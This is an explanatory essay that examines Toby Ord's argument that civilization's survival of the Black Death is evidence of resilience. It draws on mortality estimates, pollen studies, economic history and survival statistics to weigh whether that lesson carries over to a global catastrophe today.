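# The Black Death in Toby Ord's The Precipice as evidence of civilizational resilience

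## The argument Ord draws from the Black Death

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the Black Death is evidence of how much human civilization can withstand. The plague killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, but European civilization did not collapse. Ord infers that civilization today would probably survive a disaster with a similar death rate, even a global one.

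*The Precipice* is about the ways humanity could lose its entire future. Ord, who works on ethics at Oxford, considers asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence, and estimates the total chance of such a loss this century at about one in six. He writes in his introduction that he tried to include the key points "even if they cut against my narrative". The Black Death is one of these points because it is reassuring evidence.

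The Black Death was an epidemic of plague, a bacterial disease that fleas spread between rodents and people. It reached Europe in 1347 and had crossed most of the continent by about 1352, but it also struck other regions. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, dates the wider pandemic to 1335–1355 and puts the death toll, which historians still dispute, at 20 to 75 million, about a tenth of everyone then alive.

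### What Ord wrote

Ord makes this argument mainly in the book's section on pandemics, after short accounts of the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century, the Black Death, the diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas, and the 1918 flu. He writes that civilization did "falter, but recover" in the areas that the great plagues struck. A regional death rate of 25 to 50 percent did not cause a continent-wide collapse. The plague changed the relative fortunes of empires and may have greatly altered the course of history. But Ord thinks its outcome is, "if anything", a reason to expect that civilization would probably survive later disasters with similar death rates, "even if they were global in scale". The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) quotes the passage in *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of essays critical of Ord's risk estimates.

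The book came out as Covid-19 was spreading. On 6 March 2020 the Guardian ran *Why we need worst-case thinking to prevent pandemics*, which the Future of Humanity Institute, Ord's research group at Oxford, described as an edited extract from the book that sets Covid-19 beside earlier pandemics. The next day Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a podcast interview in which Ord made the point again, more loosely. He said that the Black Death killed something like a third of Europeans without any regional collapse of civilization, and that "things just kind of moved through". In such cases, he said, "we do seem to be quite robust".

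Ord draws a stronger conclusion in a second passage, in the book's chapter on existential risk. In the authorised Japanese translation of *The Precipice*, he writes that Europe lost 20 to 50 percent of its people, a slightly wider range than in the pandemics section, but that civilization stayed firmly in place. He infers from this that civilization would collapse only if more than 50 percent of people died in every region of the world.

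The claim that collapse would take a death rate above 50 percent everywhere is bolder than the claim about pandemics, which says only that civilization would probably survive a death rate like the Black Death's. A single case of survival can show that a certain death rate wasn't enough to cause collapse on one occasion, but it can't establish a threshold. The uncertainty about the death toll also matters. If the plague killed a quarter of Europe, then Europe's survival is direct evidence about losing a quarter, and applying it to losing half requires a further argument. The weaker claim is the one worth defending, and even Thorstad, who thinks Ord greatly overstates the danger from pandemics, says that he drew a similar lesson from the same history.

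### What would count as an existential catastrophe

Ord's conclusion is about existential catastrophes, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk is a risk that threatens to cause one. Ord sorts these catastrophes by the kind of future in which humanity gets stuck. Extinction leaves a world without humans, unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilization, and unrecoverable dystopia leaves civilization in a terrible form, with little or no value. When the Los Angeles Review of Books asked him for examples other than extinction, Ord described a catastrophe that brings down civilization and also ruins the environment, so that the survivors can never rebuild.

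Mass death is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. A permanent dystopia would be one, and it might begin without killing anyone. Ord borrows a thought experiment from his teacher, the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a nuclear war kills 99 percent of the world's people and the survivors rebuild everything after centuries of dark age. This would be the worst event in history up to that point, but not an existential catastrophe, because humanity recovers. Such an event is usually called a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills a large share of the world's people, whether or not humanity later recovers. Ord says in his introduction that "new dark ages" would be terrible but are not his topic.

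Ord's argument from the Black Death is less comforting than it may sound. He claims that humanity would probably still have a future after losing a quarter to a half of its present population, which is roughly two to four billion people.

One objection to the word "unrecoverable" is that we can only assess how probable recovery is. After any disaster, there is some chance that the survivors rebuild and some chance that they die out first, and these chances vary by degrees, from a financial crisis to a ruined planet. On this view, we should ask how much each disaster raises the chance of an early end, because sorting disasters into recoverable and unrecoverable discards information. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) notes a related difficulty. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact deprives humanity of most of the value of its future,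 nobody can be sure in advance which events qualify. Even shortly after a dictatorship had taken over the world, an observer could not know for certain that it would last.

Ord allows that a slim chance of recovery may remain after an existential catastrophe. By the test he offers in the interview, an event that ends civilization is an existential catastrophe if and only if it leaves humanity more likely to die out before rebuilding civilization than to rebuild it.

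This makes "unrecoverable" precise enough to use, but the cutoff is arbitrary, since a disaster that leaves a 51 percent chance of dying out counts and one that leaves a 49 percent chance does not. Greaves considers a definition that makes the arbitrariness explicit, in which an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys a large fraction of the *expected* value of humanity's future (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). "A large fraction" is vague. She suggests 90 percent and says that 50 percent would also be reasonable.

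Under two simplifying assumptions, Ord's test is the same as Greaves's definition with the threshold at one half. The assumptions are that a rebuilt civilization would have prospects as good as the original's, and that the risks humanity runs anyway can be ignored. A disaster that leaves a probability *q* that humanity dies out before rebuilding then destroys a fraction *q* of the expected value of the future.

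The objection does have a consequence for the Black Death. A worldwide plague that left a one in ten chance of never recovering would fall well short of an existential catastrophe on either definition, but it would still have wiped out a tenth of everything humanity could expect from its future. Saying that a plague would probably not be an existential catastrophe therefore doesn't rule out existential risk, and Ord never treats it as if it did. He told Wiblin and colleagues that some people put the chance of recovery from a collapse at 99.9 percent and others at about 10 percent, on very little information, and that he was not an expert.

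### Collapse in the strict sense

Ord uses "collapse" to mean that civilization disappears from the whole Earth, at least for a time, and people live as they did before farming, without writing, cities or law. Many other writers use the word for a breakdown of order, a loss of technology or the end of a culture. Collapse in Ord's sense has never happened, and he adds that not even a single continent has gone through it.

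Ord's discussion of nuclear war shows how demanding his definition of collapse is. In the interview, he considers New Zealand after a war in the northern hemisphere and the dark, freezing years that might follow. New Zealanders might get no more microprocessors from China, but they could fish, and Ord finds it hard to see why their industrial society would end. If it survived, civilization would not have collapsed in his sense, whatever had happened elsewhere.

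The same definition explains why he sets aside the best-known collapses in history. When the western Roman Empire fell, political authority broke up, but most of the people and the cities survived. The eastern half of the empire continued, and China and the Americas were unaffected. Scholars who study how long civilizations last often count successive Egyptian dynasties as separate civilizations. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he didn't see why almost any of these lifespans were relevant. The end of a dynasty is a change of government, which is little evidence of whether cities and writing could vanish from the planet.

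Ord acknowledged that someone could make the lifespans relevant by arguing that the whole world is now as interconnected as a single ancient civilization was, and so could fall as Rome fell, but he doubted that this was quite true. His own argument has the same problem, because it draws a lesson about the world from the Black Death, which was also a regional event. The Black Death is much more relevant evidence, since it shows what happens to cities, farms and institutions when a huge share of the people die within a few years, while a dynasty's lifespan measures how long a government lasts. Still, it is as fair to ask how a medieval region resembles the modern world when the evidence is reassuring as when it is alarming.

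The strict sense also makes survival easy, since a society could lose half its people, most of its trade and much of its learning without collapsing. Ibn Khaldûn, the Arab historian who lived through the Black Death, wrote in 1377 that it had "swallowed up many of the good things of civilization and wiped them out". Ian Morris (2017) opens *Plagues and Socioeconomic Collapse* with this line. The description is compatible with everything Ord says, because a civilization can lose many good things and still keep its cities, writing and law.

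Ord is not sure that he has chosen the right level of collapse to focus on. He said in the interview that less severe collapses might be more dangerous overall. Humanity would be more likely to recover from one, but they might be so much more probable that they give humanity more chances to go wrong. He noted that other researchers worry more about a fall to pre-industrial conditions. The Black Death is poor evidence about that kind of collapse because medieval Europe was already pre-industrial.

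### The argument in steps

Ord gives the argument in a few sentences and does not number its parts. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion.

1. **The death rate.** The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people of Europe.
2. **No collapse, then recovery.** European civilization faltered under this loss but did not collapse, and it later recovered.
3. **From Europe then to the world now.** If one continent came through such a death rate in the fourteenth century, civilization as a whole would probably come through a similar death rate today, even if the deaths occurred everywhere at once.

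Ord concludes that an event that killed a quarter to a half of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but probably not an existential one.

The first two premises are historical, so researchers can test them against records and archaeology. In the second, "collapse" has to mean the regional loss of cities, writing and law across a continent, because the Black Death never reached the Americas and could not have ended civilization everywhere. Its failure to do so would therefore not be evidence of resilience. Ord does not say whether "recovered" refers to population, living standards, states or technical progress, which need not have recovered at the same time.

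The argument depends most on its third premise, which historical records cannot settle. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the Black Death killed between about 5 and 14 percent of the world's people, and that neither the epidemics in the Americas nor the 1918 flu killed more than about a tenth. A worldwide death rate of 25 to 50 percent would be far higher than any of these. The premise therefore requires extrapolating from the medieval world to the industrial one, and from a region with living neighbours to a whole planet, which has none.

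Refuting one of the premises would not by itself show that a worldwide Black Death would be an existential catastrophe, because Ord also thinks survivors would probably rebuild civilization if it collapsed. Civilization has arisen independently at least seven times, according to the chapter on existential risk, and survivors would have advantages that the first farmers lacked: domesticated crops and animals, scrap metal in the ruins, and books. A plague would therefore be an existential catastrophe only if it brought down civilization everywhere and left humanity more likely to die out than to rebuild. Ord considers it unlikely that a natural pandemic would kill everyone, mainly because humanity and similar species have lasted so long, so he attributes most of the remaining existential risk from natural pandemics to permanent collapse.

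Ord does not treat the past as a guarantee. In the passage that Thorstad quotes, he asks whether modern conditions have made pandemics more or less dangerous. People are far more numerous, live closer together and travel more, but they also have modern medicine and public health. Ord finds it hard to say which set of changes has the larger effect, and he calls this uncertainty "ultimately bad news" because the species' long survival had looked like powerful evidence that the risk was tiny, and changed conditions have weakened that evidence. The same doubt applies to the Black Death, which people also survived under conditions that no longer hold.

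## How many people died and how societies recovered

Fourteenth-century Europe had no death certificates and almost no censuses, so historians infer the Black Death's toll from records that officials kept for other reasons. In *Measuring the Black Death*, the global-health researcher Dattani describes the main kinds: tax rolls, rent rolls from manors (the estates of medieval lords), and church records of when a parish got a new priest. Most of these records come from what are now Italy, England, Spain, France and Germany, which were more urban than the rest of the continent.

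The lists of new priests are hard to interpret. In several English dioceses, the number of new priests suggests a death rate between 40 and 73 percent. But some of the missing priests may have fled or resigned, and sometimes a priest and his successor both died before anyone recorded it. Priests' death rate may also differ from their parishioners', because priests visited the sick and tended to live in houses with grain stores, which attract rats.

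Tax and rent rolls usually name only the householders who paid, which leaves out most women, all children and the poor. The Norwegian historian Benedictow, in *The Black Death*, makes two corrections for this. He first adds 2.5 to 3 percentage points because the poorer half of the population died at a somewhat higher rate. He then allows for deaths in households whose head survived, using Tuscan censuses in which the average rural household shrank from 4.5 people to 4, a loss of one ninth. Suppose a roll shows that 45 percent of householders died. The first correction raises this to about 48 percent. The remaining 52 percent of households are on average a ninth smaller, so 46 percent of the people are still alive and the death rate is 54 percent, nine points above the roll's figure. The second correction is less certain, since survivors moved into empty houses and took new jobs, which would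 have changed household sizes for reasons other than death.

Historians can reach different death rates even from the same documents. The Tuscan commune of San Gimignano drew up tax lists in 1332 and 1350. Benedictow concludes from them that 60 percent of the people died, while the historian John Aberth gets 52 percent. Any estimate based on comparing the lists assumes that the population was stable between 1332 and the plague.

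Estimates of Europe's death toll have risen over time. Until about 1960, most researchers estimated that 20 to 30 percent of the population died, based on very few studies of ordinary people. Many local studies followed, and Benedictow concluded from them that about 60 percent of Europeans died, or roughly 50 million out of 80 million. He later raised this to 65 percent, as Zimmer (2022) reported in the New York Times. Aberth estimates 51 to 58 percent. The economists Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama estimated an average of 38.75 percent for western Europe, using data on more than a hundred cities. The Oxford historian James Belich argues in *The World the Plague Made* that the first wave halved western Europe's population, but the true toll is still widely contested, according to *A Global History of the Black Death* (2022), Undark's review of his book.

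Ord's range of 25 to 50 percent therefore leaves out the highest estimates. This is the cautious choice for his argument, because a higher toll would make Europe's survival stronger evidence of resilience.

Much of the disagreement is about places without good records. Benedictow finds very similar death rates from Spain to England, so he extends them to the rest of Europe. He also thinks plague killed a larger share of villagers than of townspeople, because it was carried by rats and their fleas and could spread without crowds.

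### Evidence from pollen

In *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity* (2022), Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues doubt both claims. Many of the detailed records come from towns, but 75 to 95 percent of people in every region lived in the countryside. The researchers think crowding and poor sanitation may have made plague worse in towns. They also say that there is no direct evidence of the plague for some regions, such as Bohemia, and that historians had used death rates from elsewhere instead.

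They looked instead at pollen preserved in mud. Some of the pollen that plants release each year sinks to the bottom of lakes and wetlands, where successive layers keep a rough record of what grew nearby. Medieval farming needed so much labour that a region which lost half its people could hardly have kept growing grain in all its fields, especially if the plague killed people of working age. *Young Adults Were Hit Especially Hard by the Black Death, Study Finds* (2026) reports that in British burials, people aged 15 to 24 appear particularly vulnerable. If a region lost that many people, cereal pollen should fall, and pollen from the shrubs and trees that take over abandoned fields within five to ten years should rise. Pollen from mature forest should follow decades later.

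The team collected 1,634 samples from 261 sites in 19 present-day countries, covering 1250 to 1450, and grouped the sites into 21 historical regions. They put the pollen counts from each site on a common scale, averaged them by region, and compared the century before the plague with the century after it. To judge whether a difference might be due to chance, they recalculated it on 10,000 random resamples of the data. They also checked the method by comparing cereal pollen in Sweden and Poland with the payments each country made to the pope, and found that the two moved in line.

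Zimmer counted catastrophic changes in seven of the 21 regions. Farming shrank sharply in places including Greece, central Italy and southern Sweden, and forest spread over old fields in central Italy. Little changed in some other regions, including Catalonia and Czechia, according to a summary by the researchers published by Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Farming expanded in Poland, the Baltic countries, Ireland and central Spain. Izdebski told Zimmer that "we cannot any longer say that it killed half of Europe", but the team did not offer a new death toll because no method yet exists for converting pollen data into numbers of people.

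The grain trade is one likely reason that plague affected regions unevenly. Izdebski and colleagues point out that Venetian merchants brought plague along with grain from the Black Sea, and that plague hardly spread in north-western Italy, which did not depend on grain from overseas. In a 2025 paper described in the University of Cambridge's *Volcanic eruptions set off a chain of events*, Martin Bauch and Ulf Büntgen argue that these imports eased a famine and introduced the Black Death.

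The pollen results are fairly robust. When the team compared only 50 years on either side of the plague, cereal pollen changed in the same direction as in the longer comparison in 20 of 21 regions. With 25 years on either side, it did so in 16 of 19. The 25-year check is weaker than it sounds because the records have an average resolution of 58 years. The study also has no data for central and northern England or the Low Countries, where historians have studied the plague most closely.

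Aberth told Zimmer that he still believes about half of Europeans died. He doubts that plague could have spared whole regions so closely connected by trade and travel, and he suggests that immigrants may have refilled the empty land. Izdebski replied that the documented migrations were far too small, and asked where hundreds of thousands of migrants would have come from if half the population had died everywhere. This is a good answer to the claim that half died everywhere, but it doesn't rule out smaller losses. A fast-growing country like Poland could have lost, say, a fifth of its people and still have farmed more land on average in the following century than in the one before.

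The historian Curtis (2022), in *Reduction in grain pollen indicates population decline*, objects that a drop in grain pollen shows that a population fell, but not that the Black Death caused it. Izdebski and colleagues had partly conceded this by allowing that the next major plague, around 1360, may explain some of the abandoned land. If so, the first wave was milder than it looks, even in the regions that seem devastated.

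Gordon, Fagan and colleagues (2026), in *Black Death land abandonment drove European diversity losses*, found a similarly uneven pattern in 109 pollen records. Cereal farming declined at 32 sites between the thirteenth and fifteenth centuries and held steady or grew at 62, while the other 15 had no cereals. This is only loose confirmation, because they were studying plant diversity, their comparison also spans the Great Famine of 1315–1317, and both teams drew on the European Pollen Database.

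If the pollen researchers are right, Europe is a weaker precedent for a disaster that strikes everywhere, because its worst-hit regions could trade with places that were still working normally and take in people from them. Those regions are still informative, though. According to Thomas Asbridge's recent history, which pmjuul reviews in *Bring Out Your Dead*, Florence shrank from at least 90,000 people to 37,000 by 1427. By then it was also one of the centres of the Renaissance.

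### The share of the world's people who died

Ord's conclusion is about a worldwide disaster, so the global death rate also matters. About 450 million people were alive in 1346, so his estimate that 5 to 14 percent of them died means 22 to 63 million deaths. Steinhardt, in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, uses a toll of 122 million, or 27 percent. If that figure were right, humanity would have survived a global death rate within Ord's range for Europe, and he would have to extrapolate much less from Europe to the world.

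Fabiano (2023) builds up an estimate of the death toll region by region in *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*. The last column applies his percentages to a world population of 450 million.

| Region | Assumed death rate | Share of world killed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | one third | 5.5% | 25 million |
| Middle East and North Africa | one third | 1.5% | 7 million |
| China | one sixth | 3% | 13 million |
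| Total | | 10% | 45 million |

A higher toll in Europe cannot explain the gap between 10 and 27 percent. Using Benedictow's estimate of 50 million European deaths instead of 25 million raises the total to about 70 million, or 16 percent. Even if all of Europe's roughly 80 million people had died, the total would have been about 100 million, which is still below 27 percent.

The gap depends mainly on Asia, where almost no records exist. If Benedictow's figure for Europe and Fabiano's for the Middle East and North Africa are right, a total of 122 million would require about 65 million deaths elsewhere. Morris writes that the plague seems to have barely touched India, Southeast Asia, Japan or sub-Saharan Africa, which leaves mostly China. Fabiano's figures imply that China had about 80 million people, so about four in five of them would have had to die.

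That is hard to believe. Morris himself puts China's losses at a third to a half, and the medical review *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* says the Chinese outbreaks of the period were unrelated to the Black Death. Ord's range could be somewhat too low, especially if Benedictow is right about Europe, but the worldwide death rate was probably well under a quarter.

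Reviewers of Asbridge's book report that it puts the death toll at about 100 million across Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. On the population figures used here, the whole region had only about 100 million people before the plague, so that toll would mean almost everyone died. Yet pmjuul describes it as roughly half of the population of Europe and the Middle East, and the historian Peter Frankopan, in a review for the New Statesman, calls it more than a quarter of the region's people.

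### What recovered in Europe, and when

Europe's population recovered slowly because the plague kept coming back, and many places needed some 250 years to regain their earlier numbers. Belich counts about 30 major epidemics over more than three centuries. *Selective mortality during famine and plague events in medieval London* gives a death rate of 30 to 60 percent for affected populations in England in 1348–1350, and another 10 to 30 percent in 1361. A place that suffered both would have lost 37 to 72 percent of its people, ignoring births. England had 4.8 million people before the Black Death and 1.9 million in 1450, according to figures pmjuul takes from Asbridge.

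Europe went through a century or more of repeated losses, and in some places the first wave was not the worst. The historian Joris Roosen told Zimmer that in Hainaut, in present-day Belgium, later outbreaks caused spikes in inheritance tax as large as the Black Death's, or larger. Surviving all this without collapse is arguably a harder test than surviving one bad outbreak. But the repeated losses also meant that Europe's population had not recovered at all a hundred years after the Black Death.

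Wages, by contrast, rose. The plague killed people but left fields, ploughs, animals and houses intact. When England's population had fallen from 4.8 to 1.9 million, there was two and a half times as much land per person. Survivors could give up the poorest soils and work the best ones, so each worker produced more. Lords had to compete for workers and tenants, because a labourer who disliked an offer could look for a better one in the next village. Many goods also became cheaper because there were fewer people to buy them. Frankopan (2026), in *What did the Black Death ever do for us?*, mentions horses, wagons, protein and property. Higher pay and lower prices together raised *real* wages, meaning what a day's pay could buy.

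In England, the Statute of Labourers of 1351 ordered people to work for what they had earned before the plague, but such laws could not hold wages down for long. According to research that Morris summarises, the incomes of ordinary Europeans had doubled by 1450.

If average income in England also doubled, the country's total output in 1450 was still about a fifth lower than before the plague, because the population had fallen by 60 percent. The gains were also uneven. Landowners had to pay more for labour. According to Asbridge, Christian mobs who blamed Jews for the plague had destroyed more than 200 Jewish communities by 1351. Prospect's *The bright side of the Black Death* (2022), another review of Belich, describes how the shortage of labour helped revive the Mediterranean slave trade.

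Most western European states survived. Belich argues that further east, the plague played a major part in the fall of the Byzantine Empire and of the Golden Horde, the Mongol state in the steppes north of the Black Sea, and in the rise of the Ottoman and Timurid empires. Learning also suffered, at least for a while. Book production collapsed because authors and copyists had died and the surviving copyists cost more to hire. Belich thinks this expense pushed Europeans towards printing. Yet Doubleday (2021), in *Renaissance or Resilience?*, counts the fifty years after the plague, which produced Boccaccio's *Decameron* and Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*, among the most vibrant in European history.

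### Egypt and the Americas

Egypt did much worse than England. The usual estimate is that the plague killed about a third of Egyptians, which is no higher than many estimates for England, although Asbridge thinks Cairo may have lost 80 percent of its people. According to Morris, the historian Stuart Borsch compared the two countries in a 2005 book and concluded that Egypt began a long economic decline after 1350.

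The difference lies partly in how each country grew its food. An English village that lost half its workers could leave half its land idle and still farm the rest. Egyptian farming depended on canals and dikes that spread the Nile's yearly flood over the fields, and maintaining them took constant work by many people. When too few people were left to do this, even the survivors' fields could fail, so a smaller population did not necessarily have more good land per person.

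Politics made this worse. In Asbridge's account, the Mamluks, the military class that ruled Egypt, suppressed demands for higher wages and let the irrigation system fall into disrepair by not investing in it. The weakened state fell to the Ottomans in 1517, but this was 170 years after the plague arrived, and Cairo remained a great city, so Egypt did not collapse in Ord's sense. Egypt's experience does show that scarce labour does not automatically make survivors richer.

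Whole states collapsed in the Americas after 1492. Steinhardt lists 6 million deaths from smallpox in Mexico in 1519–1520 and 9 million from an epidemic there in 1545–1548. The Spanish and their local allies took the Aztec capital in 1521, soon after the smallpox epidemic, and the Spanish began conquering the Inca Empire in 1532. Disease killed more people than war did, but the conquerors exploited the disorder and then prevented the old states from re-forming. Medieval Europe faced wars and the Ottoman advance, but no invader took over the whole continent during the plague.

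Morris sees a similar combination of disease and invasion in Asia. Jurchen and Mongol invasions had already set China back in the thirteenth century, and migration across the steppe then helped spread the Black Death, so he thinks the effects of migration and disease cannot really be separated. He also leaves open what part disease played in some older collapses, such as the Indus Valley civilization's after 1900 BC, because too little evidence survives. These cases suggest that a plague is most dangerous to a society when it faces another threat at the same time.

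Asbridge concludes, much as Ord does, that people have the capacity "to bend, rather than break", and that civilization did not break down. He is right about civilization in the strict sense, since cities, writing and law continued across Europe and the Middle East. Ord's stronger phrase, "falter, but recover", fits western Europe, where ordinary survivors were better off within a century, even though the population took more than two centuries to return to its earlier level. It doesn't fit Mamluk Egypt, whose irrigation economy was still declining when the state fell, and it is false of the Aztec and Inca states, which never recovered.

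## Whether the lesson holds for a global catastrophe today

Ord extends the lesson from Europe to the whole world in half a sentence of his pandemics passage, without a separate argument. One objection is that other continents can sell grain to a continent struck by disaster, send it settlers and teach it what it has forgotten, but a worldwide disaster leaves no outsiders to help.

Few outsiders were in a position to rescue medieval Europe, which weakens this objection. Europe's nearest neighbours, in the Middle East and North Africa, were losing people at a similar rate. The most important help probably came from European regions where plague had killed fewer people. A worldwide plague would probably be uneven too. Luisa Rodriguez, who researched the aftermath of civilizational collapse with funding from the Forethought Foundation, finds it "extremely difficult" to think of a catastrophe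 that would affect the whole world equally. A worldwide death rate of 40 percent could mean 70 percent in some countries and 10 percent in others.

Ord's strict definition of collapse also helps his argument here, because it requires civilization to disappear from every region. Suppose the world has ten regions and a plague gives each a one in three chance of collapse. If each region's outcome were independent of the others, the chance that all ten would collapse is about 1 in 59,000.

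But their fates are linked. In an interview in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, the Cambridge scholar Luke Kemp argues that past collapses were regional, while people now live in "one single, interconnected global Goliath". (Goliath is his name for societies built on domination.) According to Penguin's description of his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a future collapse will probably be "global, swift and irreversible".

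History offers some support for the worry about interconnection. According to *The people's history of collapse*, a review of Kemp's book, the empires of the late Bronze Age relied on one another for food and tin, and most of them fell once raids, a changing climate and other shocks disrupted these links. Many regions of the Roman Empire had specialised in producing goods for a huge market, and they suffered when that market vanished.

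These cases show that trade can spread a breakdown, but they are weak evidence that a breakdown would be irreversible. Both were regional, and cities and writing eventually flourished again in the places that lost them. Kemp says people became taller and healthier after Rome fell. But most people today could not feed themselves if they lost their government, as ancient farmers often could.

### How much one survival can prove

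A second objection is that the Black Death is only one case. Suppose someone knows nothing about how fragile civilizations are and treats every probability of collapse between 0 and 100 percent as equally plausible (a uniform prior). She then learns that a civilization survived a terrible plague. The high probabilities now look less plausible, because survival would have been unlikely if they were correct.

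If the probability of collapse in each disaster is *p*, the probability of surviving *n* disasters in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging *p* with these probabilities as weights gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next disaster causes a collapse. This is one in two before she has any evidence, and one in three after a single survival. Jim Terry, in an online comment about past catastrophes, lists the Plague of Justinian and the Mongol conquests among disasters that killed at least a tenth of the world's people. Adding these two makes three survivals and lowers the probability to one in five. If she also counts the fall of the Aztec state as a collapse, the probability returns to one in three.

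She would need 58 survivals and no collapses to be 95 percent sure that *p* is below 5 percent, and there have not been 58 disasters on the scale of the Black Death. After *n* survivals, the probability that *p* is above 5 percent is 0.95 raised to the power *n* + 1, which first falls below 5 percent when *n* is 58.

This calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes we know less than we do. Historians know a lot about what medieval people ate, who grew it and what survived the plague. The calculation also assumes that the odds of survival are the same for every disaster, although a plague today would strike very different societies from those of 1348. Ord's argument therefore has to rest on why Europe survived and whether the same reasons apply now.

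### Humanity's long survival

Ord also argues for resilience from the whole of human history rather than a single case. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1 percent per century, humanity would almost certainly have died out long ago. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that this record suggests a natural extinction risk below about 1 in 2,000 per century.

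The rule of thumb estimates the risk per century as one divided by the number of centuries survived. The result is much less reassuring for civilization than for the species, because civilization is far younger. The last column of the table gives a more cautious limit, the risk per century at which the chance of surviving that long would have been only one in ten.

| What has survived | Centuries | Rule of thumb | Cautious limit |
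|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| Cities | 50 | 2% | 4.5% |
| Industrial society | 2 | 50% | 68% |

Two centuries of industrial society tell us almost nothing about how long it can last.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) apply the argument to the species in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assume a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, humanity would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so they rule out higher rates with near certainty. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten. If the count starts two million years ago, with the genus *Homo*, the rate that gives a one in ten chance falls to 1 in 870,000.

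These limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or declined, which excludes nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Natural disease falls in between, because modern travel can spread it further. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for natural disease to have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction today, modern conditions must have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by 870 under their tightest limit. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) cite risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that the estimate ignores how old threats might interact with modern civilization's fragile systems. Ord replies that humanity is also sturdier than it was, because it lived on one continent for most of its existence but now lives on many and grows a wider range of crops.

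A long record of survival is also ambiguous, because humanity may have been resilient or may have faced few disasters that could have wiped it out. Ord acknowledged this in the interview. The Black Death is better evidence of resilience, even though it is a single case, because the disaster certainly happened.

Both kinds of evidence may suffer from survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough for someone to study them. If there were thousands of inhabited planets and disasters killed everyone on most of them, the people on the remaining planets would all have an unbroken record of survival and might wrongly conclude that they had never been in much danger.

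Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their limits, using four models of how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. If the extinction rate were very high, most of the few species that reached this stage would have done so unusually fast, so their records would be short, but humanity's is long. In the simplest model, correcting for the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The bias is severe only if scientific observers almost never appear early, which the researchers find implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

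The bias hardly affects the evidence from the Black Death. If Europe had collapsed in 1350, scholars in China or Cairo could have recorded it, just as historians today write about the Aztecs and the Inca. The bias has more effect on the evidence that civilization has never collapsed everywhere, because a world that had permanently lost writing would have no historians to notice. Writers can also introduce bias by choosing Europe as their example because it recovered, which is a good reason to consider Egypt and the Americas too.

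### Whether Europe's advantages still exist

Medieval Europe had two advantages. The plague left fields, tools and buildings intact, and most people lived in the countryside, close to where their food grew. The first would still exist in a pandemic today. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) note that pandemics leave infrastructure standing and might not reach some remote islands and isolated peoples. But the second has largely gone, because most people now depend on others for their food and water. Baum and colleagues think that if those supplies failed, subsistence farmers and hunter-gatherers, who are among the world's poorest people, might be among the best off.

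Rodriguez considers a catastrophe that kills half the world's people without major damage to infrastructure or the climate, which is almost exactly the case Ord has in mind. By "collapse" she means that nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power, transport and effective government, fail at the same time for more than six months. This is a weaker sense than Ord's, since towns, writing and traditional farming could survive it.

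Some experts expect a collapse of this kind even if half the world's people or fewer die. They include Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilization, and several Princeton researchers who study global systemic risk. They argue that making modern systems more efficient has left them less able to absorb large shocks. Rodriguez heard from one expert that some specialists expect the economy to collapse if 40 percent of people have died or stopped working, but she could not find a written source for this.

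Rodriguez disagrees. Four billion people would still be alive, and she finds it hard to imagine that they couldn't keep critical systems running in at least some places. Most of the experts she consulted also thought it extremely unlikely that they would fail everywhere. Her case is plausible, since about four billion people ran an industrial economy in the mid-1970s. But the survivors of a plague would inherit an economy built for twice as many people, with random gaps among those who knew how to operate it.

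If Rodriguez is wrong about this, the comparison with the Black Death fails. In her scenario, several billion survivors would at first live on food from shops and warehouses. They would fight over these supplies, which would keep a smaller number alive for one to ten years. After that, she expects tens of millions of people, about 1 percent of today's population, to survive indefinitely by farming, hunting and gathering. A plague that directly killed half the world's people would thus lead to a final death rate of about 99 percent, far beyond anything that happened in medieval Europe.

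Humanity would probably still survive. Rodriguez estimates that there are one to two billion subsistence farmers. If half of them died and only a tenth of the rest could keep farming, 50 to 100 million people would still know how to feed themselves. City dwellers would have a harder time. More than a hundred members of the Franklin Expedition slowly died in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt as the local Inuit did.

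Rodriguez thinks extinction would become more likely than not only if between 99.999 and 99.9999 percent of people died, leaving between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, because every scattered group of survivors would have to die out. Suppose that eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99 to the power 800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, each with the same chance of dying out, the chance of extinction rises to 45 percent, but groups that large seem unlikely to fail so often. The calculation also assumes that the groups fail independently, which would not be true if a lasting change in the climate threatened them all.

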